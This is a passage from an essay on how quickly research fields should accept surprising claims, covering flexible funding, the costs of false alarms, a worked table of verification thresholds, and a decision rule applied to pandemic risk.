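Researchers who privately accept a new result may still go on with their old work because changing subject would set them back, as the citation penalty for doing so suggests. A funder could make the move easier by backing people for several years and letting them choose their topics. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's investigators wrote roughly twice as many papers in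 the top 1% by citations and moved towards newer topics. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before.

That comparison did not assign scientists to funding at random, and it measured what they worked on rather than what they believed. The same institute stopped funding Prusiner while he was looking for the prion. No one seems to have tested whether flexible funding makes AI researchers respond sooner to evidence, and it might instead help them follow fashions.

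### What a false alarm costs

People who respond faster to the same evidence will also be wrong more often. METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed programmers down was sound, and Lifland moved his AGI forecast later partly because of it. Within a year, AI seemed to be speeding up the same programmers, so a forecaster who had ignored the finding would have been wrong about 2025 but right about 2026.

How quickly a field should accept a surprising claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a field meets 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true. Each check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and the field accepts a claim after it passes a set number of independent checks. Delaying a true claim by one check does one unit of harm, and rejecting a true claim does ten. The last three columns give the total harm when accepting a false claim does 1, 10 or 100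 units.

| Checks required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Total cost (1) | Total cost (10) | Total cost (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 280 | 1,090 | 9,190 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 361 | 442 | 1,252 |
| 3 | 73 | 0.9 | 491 | 499 | 580 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.09 | 606 | 607 | 615 |

One check is best when a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, two when it does 10, and three when it does 100. A graduate student who spends a week on a method that doesn't work is in the first case, as were most of the chemists who tried cold fusion. A hospital that stops training radiologists is much nearer the third, because it can't undo the decision for years.

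A field can become faster and more accurate at once by using a better check. In the example, if a false alarm counts as 10 units of loss, a single check that passes 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones brings the total loss down to 199, against 442 for two of the weaker checks, and takes half the time. Computer-checked proofs had this effect in mathematics. Replications by many laboratories and randomised trials have a similar effect, though they are slow and their results are less certain. Urging people to be more open-minded only moves them up the table, without improving the check.

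Members of a field needn't all use the same standard, either. Zollman's simulated researchers sometimes dropped the better treatment because everyone reacted to the same unlucky results, and a few slower colleagues would have saved them. Nor do people have to wait to change a probability until the evidence is strong enough to act on. In the simplest case, acting on a claim is worthwhile when

probability that it is true > F / (F + M)

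where F is the cost of acting if it is false and M the cost of not acting if it is true. If F and M are equal, one should act above 50%. If M is 99 times as large, one should act above 1%.

The outbreak forecasts fall at the low end of this scale. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. If the loss is a trillion dollars, removing a 0.2% annual risk is worth $2 billion a year, and removing a 0.7% risk is worth $7 billion. A precaution that removed the risk entirely for $5 billion a year would be worth buying at 0.7% but not at 0.2%, even though a major outbreak almost certainly won't happen in either case.
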